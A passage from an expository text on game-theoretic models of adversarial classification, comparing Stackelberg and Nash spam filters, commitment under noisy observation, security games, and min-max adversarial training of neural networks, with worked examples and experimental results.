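The first term is a multiple of the vector w, so the change ẋᵢ − xᵢ must be one too. The attacker moves the message along w and in no other direction, since a sideways move would cost effort without changing the score. The attacked message is therefore

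ẋᵢ = xᵢ + τᵢ · w,

where the number τᵢ says how far it moves. Its new score is wᵀxᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖². Putting both expressions into the gradient condition leaves an equation with τᵢ as its only unknown, for any given w:

τᵢ + (n/ρ′) · c′ᵢ · h(wᵀxᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖², yᵢ) = 0.

Since ℓ′ is convex, h never decreases as τᵢ increases. The left side therefore always increases with τᵢ, and the equation has exactly one solution. The learner can now choose w and all the τᵢ together to minimise

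Σᵢ cᵢ · ℓ(wᵀxᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖², yᵢ) + (ρ/2) · ‖w‖²,

subject to that equation for every message. The attacker's optimisation problem has disappeared, and n equations have taken its place.

Suppose a filter uses only two words, "winner" with weight 0.8 and "meeting" with weight −0.4, so ‖w‖² = 0.8. A message that contains only "winner" is the vector (1, 0), with a score of 0.8. If τ = −0.25, the attack changes the message to (0.8, 0.1), which lowers its score to 0.6. The attacker reduces the word that looks like spam and adds a little of the word that looks legitimate, in proportion to their weights.

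The reduction makes the problem much smaller. The email provider's collection has 541,713 features, so a full altered sample of 400 messages contains about 217 million numbers. The theorem replaces these with 400 values of τ. Because the learner needs only the scores of the attacked messages, not the messages themselves, it can also use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two messages are, instead of an explicit list of features.

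The single problem is generally not convex in w and τ together, so it may still have several local optima. Brückner and Scheffer used standard solvers that find a point satisfying the necessary conditions for an optimum. These solvers require both losses to be a little smoother, and the point they find may not be the global optimum.

### Three attackers

The attacker's loss determines how it responds. Brückner and Scheffer examined three choices, two of which reproduce older methods for robust classification.

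The worst-case attacker's loss is minus the learner's loss. The two can't both be convex unless they are linear, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply. The nested problem simplifies for a different reason: both players now care about the same quantity, apart from their penalties. If a limit on the distance replaces the attacker's distance penalty, the learner minimises the highest loss that each message could cause within that limit. Suppose the learner uses the hinge loss of a support vector machine and the attacker can move each message by at most r. The worst point then lies straight along w, and the loss there is

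max(0, 1 − yᵢwᵀxᵢ + r‖w‖).

The learner therefore has to classify every message correctly with a margin of 1 + r‖w‖ to avoid any loss. This is a version of the 2007 support vector machine for invariances.

An attacker with linear loss, ℓ′ = z, wants every score as low as possible and values each reduction equally. The slope h is always 1, so with equal weights c′ᵢ = 1/n, τ = −1/ρ′ for every message, and every score drops by κ = ‖w‖²/ρ′. In the two-word filter, ρ′ = 4 gives τ = −0.25 and κ = 0.2. A learner with the hinge loss wants spam to score at least 1 and legitimate mail at most −1 after the attack, so before the attack it requires at least 1.2 for spam and at most −0.8 for legitimate mail. This is a support vector machine with uneven margins, which dates from 2003. As ρ′ grows, the attacker changes less and the model approaches an ordinary support vector machine.

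The logistic attacker has the loss log(1 + e^z), as in Nash logistic regression. The slope of this loss is close to 1 for high scores and close to 0 for low ones, so the attacker makes large changes to messages that the filter would block and very small changes to those that already get through. With ‖w‖² = 0.8, ρ′ = 4 and equal weights, a message with a score of 3 has τ = −0.236, while one with a score of −3 has τ = −0.012. Most legitimate mail has a low score, so it barely changes.

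Later researchers found a case in which the learner can compute the best solution overall. In this version both sides use squared losses, and the attacker wants the model to predict a particular number zᵢ for each item. An example would be a seller who edits product descriptions so that a model predicts a higher quality rating. If γ is the price of altering the data, the same first-order argument gives

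attacked prediction = (1 − λ) · wᵀxᵢ + λ · zᵢ, with λ = ‖w‖²/(γ + ‖w‖²).

The attacked prediction is a weighted average of the original prediction and the attacker's target, and the target counts for more when the learner's weights are large. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) notes that such bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, even with quadratic losses, but this one has structure that makes it easier to solve. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021) reduces the game to a single convex problem. *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2022) combines the weight vector w and its length into one vector of length 1, which turns the game into a least-squares problem on a sphere.

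### The Stackelberg filters on real mail

Brückner and Scheffer tested their three filters on the same four email collections as the Nash filters, again with 80 comparisons between any two methods. Each training sample held 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages. The table lists how often each Stackelberg filter did significantly better and significantly worse than another method:

| Compared with | Worst-case attacker | Linear attacker | Logistic attacker |
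|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 50–8 | 54–6 | 69–6 |
| Logistic regression | 29–0 | 48–6 | 57–5 |
| Invar-SVM | 10–39 | 23–20 | 30–18 |
| Nash logistic regression | 2–57 | 17–33 | 16–14 |

The logistic version was the best of the three. It won 23 comparisons and lost 10 against the linear version, and won 48 and lost 9 against the worst-case version. Against Nash logistic regression, it won 16 and lost 14, with no significant difference in the other 50. On this mail, the results depended heavily on the assumption about the attacker's goal and hardly at all on the order of moves.

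The baselines are less stable than the table suggests. When Brückner repeated the experiment for his 2012 thesis, the logistic Stackelberg filter beat Invar-SVM 56–1 instead of 30–18. The 2011 version of Invar-SVM was designed for an attacker who rescales features, and the 2012 version for one who deletes them. Among the ordinary methods, logistic regression beat the support vector machine 44–6 in 2011 but lost to it 2–40 in 2012. The thesis tests the Stackelberg and Nash filters against the same baselines, but not against each other. The Stackelberg filter beat logistic regression 68–5, which puts it between Nash logistic regression (59–5) and the Nash support vector machine (71–2).

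These experiments can't show whether publishing a filter is beneficial, because the spammers who wrote the test messages faced the filters in use at the time and never saw the experimental ones. The results show only that a filter trained against an anticipated attack performs better on later mail. Brückner and Scheffer also chose the penalty strengths by cross-validation, training on part of the old mail and testing on the rest, although old mail later proved unreliable for choosing ρ′ for the Nash filters.

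The predicted attack shrinks sharply as ρ′ increases. At ρ′ = 4, the logistic attacker adds or deletes about 32 words in the average spam message and 3 in the average legitimate one. At ρ′ = 64, it changes about 16 words per spam message on average and leaves legitimate mail alone. At ρ′ = 1,024, it changes fewer than two words per spam message on average.

Brückner and Scheffer also measured training times on the provider's mail, using between 50 and 3,200 messages. The game-based filters took considerably longer to train than ordinary ones. The linear version was clearly the fastest of the game-based filters, as expected, since its τᵢ are known in advance. With more training messages, the gap in training time widened and the gain in accuracy shrank. Brückner acknowledges that not all of the methods would be practical for commercial filters, which learn from millions of emails.

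### When the attacker has several best responses

A follower may have two responses that are equally good for it but very different for the leader. This happens in the earlier game of strict and lenient filters if we change the payoffs so that a spammer facing a strict filter earns 0 from both a trickle and a flood. The provider still gets 3 from a strict filter if the spammer sends a trickle and 0 if it sends a flood. A lenient filter leads to a flood and gives the provider 1.

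A provider who expects ties to go its way installs the strict filter and hopes for 3, which is the optimistic, or strong, Stackelberg equilibrium. A provider who expects ties to go against it installs the lenient filter and gets 1, which is the pessimistic, or weak, equilibrium. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (2019) presents these as the two main ways to extend backward induction to followers with more than one best response.

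Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, argue for pessimism when the follower is an attacker trying to evade a trained filter. Optimism can make sense for poisoning, where the attacker moves first and the learner, as the follower, has no reason to break ties against the attacker.

Brückner and Scheffer wrote their game in the pessimistic form, but under Theorem 1 the choice makes no difference. The squared-distance penalty gives the attacker a single best point in feature space. Several messages may share that point, but the filter gives them all the same score.

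### Pessimistic training without a unique response

Benfield and colleagues dropped the assumptions that rule out ties between the attacker's best responses. Their attacker works with the original words, each either present or absent. It chooses how often each word appears and generates new spam from those frequencies, instead of editing old messages. The learner trains on the old mail and this generated spam. A smooth curve replaces the jump between "absent" and "present", so the learner can still use derivatives. The attacker's cost function is then no longer convex, and its best response need not be unique.

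Benfield and colleagues prove that the attacker's solution need not be unique by showing that two different settings of its parameters can be equally good when it generates a single message. But both settings generate the same message, so the attacker's choice between them makes no difference to the learner. The proof therefore does not show that pessimism about ties changes the filter.

The filters that Benfield and colleagues train may not be true leader's solutions, however well they perform. The training method derives equations that an optimal filter must satisfy and searches for a point that solves them. One equation sets the derivative of the learner's cost with respect to w to zero while holding the attacker's parameters fixed. That is the learner's condition in a simultaneous game, and it fails at the leader's solution of the filter game, where the learner's cost still has a slope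 of 1/3 in d. The theorem behind the equations excludes such cases by assuming that the attacker's cost rises at least in proportion to the distance from its best response. In the filter game, the cost rises only with the square of that distance, as it does near any isolated minimum of a smooth function.

Benfield and colleagues tested the method on 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2007 and about 3.2 million genuine and fake Amazon reviews from 1998 to 2014. They trained on the oldest 2,000 items in each collection and tested on later ones year by year. They varied the amount of generated data from 5% to 25% of the spam or fake reviews in the training set.

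On email, their filter was generally worse than ordinary logistic regression up to 2001 and better in later years. From 2003 on, at least one of its settings beat the 2011 Stackelberg filter every year. On the reviews, the 2011 filter beat every setting from 2004 to 2006. At least one setting matched or beat it each year from 2007, and all of them did from 2012 to 2014. Judging the new filter by its best setting each year is generous, because a provider has to choose the setting before seeing next year's mail. Small amounts of generated data, 5% or 7.5%, usually worked best. The new model differs from the old one in its features, its attacker and its training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pessimism.

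The results also depended heavily on where the search for a solution started. Benfield and colleagues got the most consistent results by starting the attacker with word frequencies copied from real messages. They needed to do this because they had dropped the penalty for distance, so the attacker could generate anything.

*Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) restores a limit on how far the attacker can change a message. It represents each message as a vector that reflects its meaning and requires the attacked version to stay close to the original, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. In one example, the original spam warns that the reader's account has been compromised. Rewording the warning keeps the similarity at 0.992 and gives the attacker a loss of 0.869. A string of random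 letters has a similarity of only 0.735 but lowers the loss to 0.443, so an unrestricted attacker would send nonsense that is useless as spam. A minimum similarity of 0.9 rules this out.

In Benfield and colleagues' experiments, the restricted model did better on average than the existing pessimistic approach. The learner has to decide how much freedom to give the attacker. If it had both the original and disguised versions of past attacks, it could measure how much real attackers change them, but email providers rarely have the earlier drafts of a spam message. Benfield and colleagues therefore suggest trying a range of limits.

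## What observing the opponent's move changes

Moving first lowers the learner's loss in the filter game from 3/8 to 1/3, even though the attacker sees the filter before sending anything. More generally, being observed need not hurt the leader. Suppose the leader commits to its choice from a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The follower was already playing a best response to that choice in the equilibrium, so if there is only one best response, the follower plays it again and the leader gets its Nash payoff. The leader will commit to something else only if that gives it a higher payoff.

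In the filter game, the learner can commit to its Nash strictness of 1/2. The attacker's only best response is then a volume of 1/2, so the learner can guarantee a cost of at most 3/8.

### What the argument assumes

The leader must be able to commit to its Nash choice. In *The Limits of Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier study leaders who can only commit to a set of actions, such as a provider that announces a range of strictness but not the exact value. If the possible announcements are ranges that don't overlap, the leader's payoff lies between its payoffs with no commitment and with full commitment. But Bizzotto and colleagues show that other sets of possible announcements can leave the leader with less than its worst payoff in the simultaneous game.

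The follower must see the leader's choice and believe that the leader won't revise it. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point in 1960, as Huck and Müller (1998) note in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*. In the filter game, the learner would like to relax its filter once the attacker has chosen a low volume. An attacker who expects this has no reason to keep its volume low.

The follower must respond in its own interest, and the leader must know what that interest is. In a simultaneous game, the attacker can't see the defender's choice, so it would also have to know the defender's payoffs to work that choice out. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) consider this extra assumption much harder to justify in practice.

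Finally, the follower's best response to the leader's Nash choice must be unique. In the tied version of the game of strict and lenient filters, a strict filter leaves the spammer indifferent. A strict filter and a trickle form a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game that gives the provider 3. A provider who moves first can't count on the spammer choosing the trickle, and the lenient filter guarantees only 1, so moving first can leave the provider worse off than in that equilibrium.

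Such ties are common when players randomise. A follower that mixes two actions in equilibrium must be indifferent between them, since otherwise it would play only the better one. The simple argument therefore doesn't cover games with mixed equilibria.

### Committing to a probability

A leader can also commit to a mixed strategy. For example, a provider can announce how often it will run an expensive check. In the following game, the leader picks the row, the follower picks the column, and the leader's payoff is listed first.

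| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **D** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

U gives the leader 1 more than D in either column, so the leader plays U in the simultaneous game. The follower responds with L, and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to D, the follower switches to R and the leader gets 3.

Now suppose the leader commits to playing U with probability p. The follower expects p from L and 2(1 − p) from R, so R is a best response as long as p is at most 2/3. The leader expects 3 + p if the follower plays R and 1 + p if it plays L. At p = 2/3 the follower is indifferent, so the leader expects 3⅔ if the follower chooses R and 1⅔ if it chooses L.

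The leader can avoid this risk with almost no loss of payoff. At p = 0.66, the follower expects 0.68 from R and 0.66 from L, so it strictly prefers R, and the leader gets 3.66. For this reason MacQueen and Wright (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection*, consider it essentially harmless to assume that ties favour the leader. This holds in most games, but not in the tied filter game, where even a small chance of a lenient filter makes a flood strictly better than a trickle, so no adjustment gives the spammer a reason to send a trickle.

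Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 how to find the best mixed commitment efficiently. For each follower action, the leader finds the best probabilities that make this action a best response, then picks the best of these results. In the example, L is a best response if p is at least 2/3, and the leader's best choice in that range is p = 1, with a payoff of 2. R is a best response if p is at most 2/3, and the leader's best choice there is p = 2/3, with a payoff of 3⅔. Each of these calculations is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even when there are many actions.

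*Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) extends the guarantee to every finite game in which the leader can commit to a mixed strategy. The leader's possible payoffs form an interval that is at least as good as both the set of its Nash payoffs and the set of its payoffs from correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player. In generic games, which have no coincidental ties between payoffs, the interval is a single number. In the tied filter game, the leader's payoff can be anywhere from 1 to 3, depending on how the spammer breaks the tie.

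A mixed commitment works only if the follower sees the probabilities but not the action the leader draws. If the follower could see the draw, it would play L after U and R after D. A leader who played U two thirds of the time would then average 2⅓, less than the 3 it would get by always playing D.

### A slightly unreliable signal

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, separated moving first from being observed and found that even slight noise in the follower's observation eliminates the leader's advantage. If the leader picks U or D, and the follower gets a signal of that choice that is wrong 1% of the time, could the leader still play D and the follower R?

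A follower who is certain that the leader has chosen D will play R after either signal, because it treats a U signal as an error. But if the follower always plays R, the leader does better with U, where its payoff is 4 instead of 3. So D cannot be part of an equilibrium in which both players make definite choices. In the only such equilibrium, the leader plays U, the follower plays L whatever the signal, and the leader's payoff is back to 2. Huck and Müller state the general result that if the follower has a single best response to each action, the noisy game has exactly the same equilibria in definite choices as the simultaneous game.

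A follower who expects D and sees U knows that the leader has deviated only if the signal is perfect. If the signal is noisy, a follower who is certain of D can attribute U to error, so the leader can deviate unpunished. In the filter game, an attacker who is certain that the strictness is 2/3 will send 1/3 whatever its test messages show, and the learner will relax the filter. If any test result could come from any filter, then in the only equilibrium where neither player randomizes, both again choose 1/2.

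The argument depends on the follower's certainty. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion holds only if one ignores mixed equilibria, and that nobody had justified ignoring them. Bagwell had worked out the mixed equilibria of his example but based his conclusion on the pure-strategy equilibrium. Van Damme and Hurkens showed that his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small.

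In the example with 1% noise, the leader plays D about 98% of the time and U about 2%. The follower always plays R after a D signal, and plays R with probability 0.49 after a U signal. A U signal is now informative because it is twice as likely to come from a real U (joint probability 0.0196) as from a misread D (0.0098). These odds leave the follower indifferent between L and R. The leader is also indifferent, since U and D each give it about 2.99. This is close to the 3 it gets by committing to D in full view. It is well below the 3⅔ from a mixed commitment because the follower sees only a signal of the leader's action and not the probabilities.

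The noisy game has a third equilibrium, in which the leader plays U more than 99% of the time and gets about 2.01. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the three corresponding equilibria of Bagwell's example, in which each of the leader's payoffs is 2 higher than here. In both games, the equilibrium with a high chance of commitment requires a signal that is right at least three quarters of the time.

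Noise therefore makes the leader's advantage uncertain, and the outcome depends on which equilibrium the players expect. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed an equilibrium selection theory that picks the equilibrium near the Stackelberg outcome. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) found that generic games with any number of players have at least one subgame perfect outcome that approximately survives small noise.

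Huck and Müller tested the two predictions on 120 economics students. They ran three versions of a similar game, each with 20 leaders and 20 followers, and nobody met the same opponent twice in the five rounds. With a perfect signal, 15 leaders committed in the first round and 14 in the last. The number rose from 13 to 19 when the signal was right 99% of the time, and from 7 to 14 when it was right 90% of the time. Noise discouraged leaders at first, but with experience most committed.

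The followers, however, departed from the mixed equilibrium, which predicts that at 99% accuracy they would respond to about half the signals of no commitment as if the leader had committed. They did so in 4 of 18 cases. Most trusted the signal, which is enough to make commitment worthwhile. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a leader's advantage can survive because followers reason less deeply than Bagwell's argument requires.

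Commitment can lose its value when observing the leader's action reduces the follower's payoff, just as it can when observation is noisy. According to *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013), even a small reduction leaves both sides, in many standard games, with the same payoffs as if the action were hidden. A follower who is sure of the leader's choice won't accept a lower payoff to check it, and a leader whom nobody checks will deviate. Sending test messages reduces a spammer's payoff in this way. Commitment regains its value if players make mistakes but choose better actions more often than worse ones. It can also keep its value if the follower chooses how precise a signal to buy. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found a mixed equilibrium in such a contest that fully preserves the value of commitment.

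### An attacker who sees only samples

Attackers usually see only a defender's individual actions, such as where guards are posted on a particular day or how a filter classifies a particular message, and not the probabilities behind them. In *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, Muthukumar and Sahai (2019) model a follower who sees N independent draws from the leader's mixed strategy, takes the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, and plays a best response to them. The follower knows the leader has committed to a mixed strategy but doesn't know the leader's payoffs.

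In the example, the leader's best mixed commitment is now a bad idea. If it plays U with probability 2/3, then about half the time the follower will see a share of U above 2/3 and switch to L, which costs the leader 2. The leader does better by playing U less often, so that an unlucky sample is less likely to cross the threshold:

| Draws the follower sees | Payoff if U has probability 2/3 | Safer probability of U | Payoff |
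|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.55 | 0.35 | 3.30 |
| 100 | 2.63 | 0.55 | 3.53 |
| all (no error) | 3.67 | 2/3 | 3.67 |

As the number of observations grows, the original commitment's payoff approaches only 2⅔, because the error falls on the wrong side of the threshold about half the time, however small it is. Always playing D would yield 3. Muthukumar and Sahai proved that this loss persists in every game where the leader has two actions, its best commitment is mixed, and its payoff jumps at that commitment.

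They also proved that a leader can come close to the full Stackelberg payoff by moving its commitment slightly away from the threshold, with a smaller move as N increases. The follower needs enough observations to estimate the leader's probabilities, so it needs more when the leader has more actions. In simulated games with five targets to defend and random payoffs, the safer commitments did much better on average than the standard Stackelberg commitment, even when the attacker saw many draws.

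No adjustment is needed when the best commitment is a pure strategy, because all samples are then identical. The same is true in a zero-sum game, because a follower who misreads the leader can only hurt itself.

The filter game has no threshold, and sampling there is harmless to the learner for a different reason. Suppose the attacker sends N test messages, and the filter blocks each one with probability d. The attacker takes the blocked share as its estimate of d and picks the best volume for that estimate. The volume is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but right on average. The learner's cost rises linearly with volume, so its expected cost is the same as if the attacker had seen d exactly, and the best strictness is still 2/3. The errors hurt only the attacker, whose expected profit falls from 0.056 to 0.044 with ten test messages.

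So the effect of partial observation depends on how the attacker uses what it sees. Bagwell's attacker is sure what the learner will do and disregards contrary evidence, while Muthukumar and Sahai's has no prior opinion and believes the evidence completely. A spammer who knows little about a provider's costs and sends test messages to see what gets through seems closer to the second. Against such an attacker, the learner can build a reputation for strictness, as long as it stays strict while the attacker is testing.

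### When secrecy helps and when disclosure does

The leader's guarantee compares a published choice with a Nash equilibrium. In a pure-strategy equilibrium, the attacker already predicts the filter correctly, so secrecy has no value by assumption. A provider who keeps its filter secret hopes the attacker will guess wrong, a case this comparison leaves out.

An attacker's wrong guess about a secret filter can help or hurt the learner, depending on whether the guess is too high or too low. In the filter game, an attacker who can't see the filter and believes its strictness is b sends a volume a = 1 − b. If the learner can predict a, it sets d = a and its loss is a − a²/2. If it published a strictness of 2/3, its loss would be 1/3. Secrecy is better when a is below about 0.42, that is, when b is above about 0.58. An attacker who believes the strictness is 2/3 sends 1/3, and the secret learner's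 loss is 0.28. An attacker who believes it is 0.2 sends 0.8, and the loss is 0.48, so publishing would be better because it would deter this attacker.

Attackers who keep testing will eventually correct their beliefs. Muthukumar and Sahai show that the most a leader can gain over its Stackelberg payoff from a follower's misreading shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, where N is the number of draws the follower has seen. In one of their zero-sum examples, a leader gets 3/4 instead of 1/2 when the follower has seen a single draw, but the gain shrinks exponentially as the follower sees more. In her thesis, *Learning from an unknown environment*, Muthukumar (2020) concludes that a self-interested player whom others are learning about has an incentive to reveal its strategy rather than obscure it.

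Attackers differ in how much they look. De Nittis and Trovò (2018), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*, note that poachers attack often, put little effort into each attack and generally don't carry out extensive surveillance first. Suppose the attacker in the filter game sees the strictness with probability s and otherwise acts on what it expects. If it expects correctly in equilibrium and sends a₀ when it can't see the filter, the learner minimises

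s(1 − d)² + (1 − s) · a₀ · (1 − d) + d²/2.

Setting the derivative to zero and then putting a₀ = 1 − d gives

d = (1 + s)/(2 + s).

The learner's strictness rises from 1/2 when no attackers observe it to 2/3 when all of them do. At s = 1/2, the strictness is 0.6 and the learner's cost is 0.34. So the learner benefits from being observed more often when attackers' expectations are correct.

A defender can disclose its policy and still keep each decision secret. MacQueen and Wright apply this to malware detection. In the VirusTotal dataset, which covers 86 antivirus tools, no single tool detects more than 84% of the vulnerabilities that the malware files target, and most companies can't afford to run them all. A company that always runs the same few tools leaves gaps for attackers to exploit. MacQueen and Wright instead have the company draw a set of tools at random, with probabilities that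 are optimal if the attacker knows them. The company only has to keep the day's draw secret. In their comparison, this strategy did better than using the sets with the best record against past attacks or giving every set equal odds.

### Games in which the defender need not know who is watching

A defender often can't tell whether attackers are watching. Korzhyk and colleagues found a class of security games in which the defender can use the same strategy either way. In a security game, a defender assigns limited guards, patrols or other resources to targets, and an attacker picks one target. Protecting the attacked target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but the game doesn't have to be zero-sum.

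A defender has one guard for three targets, and an attacker chooses one target to attack. The attacker earns 1 if the target is unguarded and 0 if it is guarded. The defender earns 1, 2 or 3 for catching the attacker at the first, second or third target, and 0 otherwise. In the simultaneous game, the defender guards each target with probability 1/3. The attacker chooses the first, second and third targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, so the defender expects 6/11 whichever target it guards.

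A defender who leads also guards each target with probability 1/3. If it guarded the third target more often than the others, the attacker would choose one of the others. At equal probabilities, the attacker is indifferent between the three targets. If it breaks the tie in the defender's favour, it attacks the third, and the defender's expected payoff is 1 instead of 6/11. The defender can get almost as much without relying on how the attacker breaks the tie by guarding the third target slightly less often than the other two. Observation therefore raises the defender's payoff here while leaving its strategy almost unchanged.

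Korzhyk and colleagues proved that every Stackelberg strategy of the defender, with ties broken in its favour, is also a Nash strategy if any resource that can protect a set of targets can also protect every subset of that set. This condition holds at Los Angeles International Airport, where each checkpoint or dog unit covers one place at a time, but not for US air marshals, who have to fly complete round trips.

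One of their examples shows what can go wrong without the condition. The defender has one patrol, which must protect either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The attacker is never interested in targets 3 and 4, and the defender would much rather suffer an attack on target 1 than on target 2. If the attacker can't see the schedule, the defender always patrols the first pair, the attacker chooses target 2, and the defender gets −2. If the attacker can see it, the defender patrols that pair only half the time, which draws the attack to target 1 and gives the defender 9.5. In randomly generated games without the condition, such differences were rare, but they were much more common when the attacker could hit several targets at once.

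The security games that Korzhyk and colleagues study also avoid the problem of choosing among several Nash equilibria. The equilibria are interchangeable, so a defender strategy from one and an attacker strategy from another still form an equilibrium. This is because the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best payoff, and the defender can find them without knowing which equilibrium the attacker has in mind. The prediction games of Brückner and colleagues lack this interchangeability.

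Some classification games also give the learner the same strategy in both models. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) studies a defender who can use any classifier to detect attacks such as fraud, but who knows only the odds of facing each type of attacker. The paper uses Nash equilibrium because an attacker may lack perfect information about the classifier. However, the defender's equilibrium strategy also maximizes its worst-case payoff, so it would still be optimal if the attacker could see it. This is because the attacker's gains equal the defender's losses, apart from losses from false alarms, which the attacker can't affect.

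The filter game differs from this in one respect: the attacker pays to send mail, and the learner doesn't count that expense as a gain. Suppose it did, so that the learner's cost became

a(1 − d) − a²/2 + d²/2.

The Nash strictness would still be 1/2, because the learner can't change a in the simultaneous game. If the learner led, the attacker would respond with a = 1 − d, and the learner's cost would be (1 − d)²/2 + d²/2. This is also lowest at d = 1/2, so the learner would gain nothing by moving first. In the original game, the learner benefits only from less spam, not from the attacker's spending, and a stricter filter that the attacker can see reduces spam.

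## Order of moves in adversarial training of neural networks

The learner gains from moving first in the filter game because the two sides' interests are only partly opposed. Research on neural networks usually assumes that they are fully opposed. An adversarial example is an input, typically an image, that an attacker has altered so slightly that people barely notice, but that a neural network mislabels. Adversarial training prepares a network for such inputs by solving

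minimise over w: the average over all (x, y) of the largest ℓ(f(x + δ; w), y) for any ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here w denotes the network's weights, x an image, y its correct label, δ the perturbation that the attacker adds and ε the maximum size of δ. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers often let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The attacker's maximisation is nested inside the learner's minimisation, so the attacker picks each perturbation knowing the weights. This is a zero-sum game in which the learner leads.

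### Min-max and max-min

Let L(w, A) be the learner's average loss when it uses weights w and the attacker uses A, a rule that assigns a perturbation to every input. A learner who leads can hold its loss to the min-max value, the smallest loss it can guarantee when the attacker responds. If the attacker leads instead, the loss is the max-min value. The two always satisfy

max over A of min over w of L(w, A) ≤ min over w of max over A of L(w, A).

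In a zero-sum game, neither player is ever worse off moving second than moving first. For any weights w₀ and any attack A₀, the smallest loss that any weights can achieve against A₀ is at most L(w₀, A₀), which is at most the largest loss that any attack can cause against w₀. This holds when A₀ is the attacker's best opening move and w₀ is the learner's, so the loss when the attacker moves first is at most the loss when the learner moves first.

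The two values are equal, so the order of moves does not affect the loss, if both players choose from convex, compact sets and L is continuous, convex in the learner's choice and concave in the attacker's. These conditions resemble those for a Nash equilibrium in the email games. *Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves such an equality for adversarial examples, assuming a convex loss, a convex set of classifiers, and an attacker who can use any rule within the distance limit, including a random one. Linear classifiers with fixed features form a convex set, because averaging the weights of two of them averages their scores.

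Neural networks of a fixed size don't have this property. Take a tiny network with two hidden units that computes

max(0, x) − max(0, −x),

which equals x. One unit has an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1, and the other has −1 for both. Swapping the units gives different weights but the same function. Averaging the two sets of weights, however, sets every weight to 0, and the network then outputs 0 for every input. Two sets of weights can therefore both have a low loss while the point halfway between them has a high one, which a convex function doesn't allow. Bose and colleagues expect large networks to come close to the equilibrium anyway, because they form a set that is "almost convex", but their theorem doesn't cover networks with a fixed structure.

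### Two classifiers and two perturbations

The gap between the two values can be as large as the loss itself. Suppose the learner has two classifiers, A and B, and the attacker can push an image's features left or right. Each push fools exactly one classifier. The table shows the learner's loss:

| | Push left | Push right |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier A** | 1 | 0 |
| **Classifier B** | 0 | 1 |

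If the learner commits first, the attacker pushes left against classifier A and right against classifier B, so the learner loses 1 either way. If the attacker commits first, the learner picks the classifier that withstands the push and loses 0. Without randomisation, min-max is therefore 1 and max-min is 0, so the game has no Nash equilibrium unless the players randomise.

If the learner uses A with probability r, pushing left causes an expected loss of r and pushing right causes 1 − r. An attacker who knows r picks the direction with the larger loss, so the learner does best with r = 1/2, which gives an expected loss of 1/2. An attacker who moves first can also guarantee an expected loss of 1/2 by pushing left or right with equal probability. The order of moves therefore doesn't affect the expected loss when both players can randomise.

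As with other mixed commitments, the learner has to hide which classifier it has drawn. An attacker who sees that the learner has drawn A pushes left and causes a loss of 1. If the attacker sees the draw with probability s and otherwise knows only the probabilities of each classifier, the expected loss is s + (1 − s)/2, which rises from 1/2 to 1 as s goes from 0 to 1. A provider that draws one classifier and leaves it running for a month gives attackers time to find out which one it is.

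Drawing a new classifier for every input solves this problem but creates another if the attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. Each attempt fails with probability 1/2, so at least one of five independent attempts succeeds with probability 0.97.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which mixing two classifiers reduces the errors an attacker can cause. Half the items belong to the negative class and lie at 0 on a line. The other half belong to the positive class and lie at −1 or 1 with equal odds. One classifier labels everything below −1/2 positive, and the other labels everything above 1/2 positive. Each gets a quarter of the items wrong without an attack. An attacker who can move items by up to 1 makes either classifier wrong every time, but an even mixture of the two is wrong only three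 quarters of the time, because moving a negative item to −1 or 1 fools only one of them. This mixture is not the best possible defence, since labelling everything negative would be wrong only half the time, whatever the attacker did.

### Equilibria when the learner chooses a network

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that games larger than small examples can also lack a pure-strategy equilibrium. In their game, the learner can choose any classifier with a continuous score, and the attacker pays a small penalty for altering inputs. The attacker therefore moves an item only if this changes the label the classifier assigns to it. Positive items close to the boundary are moved across it, leaving only negative items in the strip they came from. The learner should then classify that strip as negative, but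 this changes the boundary, and the attack is no longer the best response.

Without the penalty, an equilibrium can exist in which the attacker pushes every item towards the boundary, even those that can't cross it, and the learner has no reason to change anything. Pinot and colleagues regard this equilibrium as pathological because it requires an attacker who doesn't mind wasted effort.

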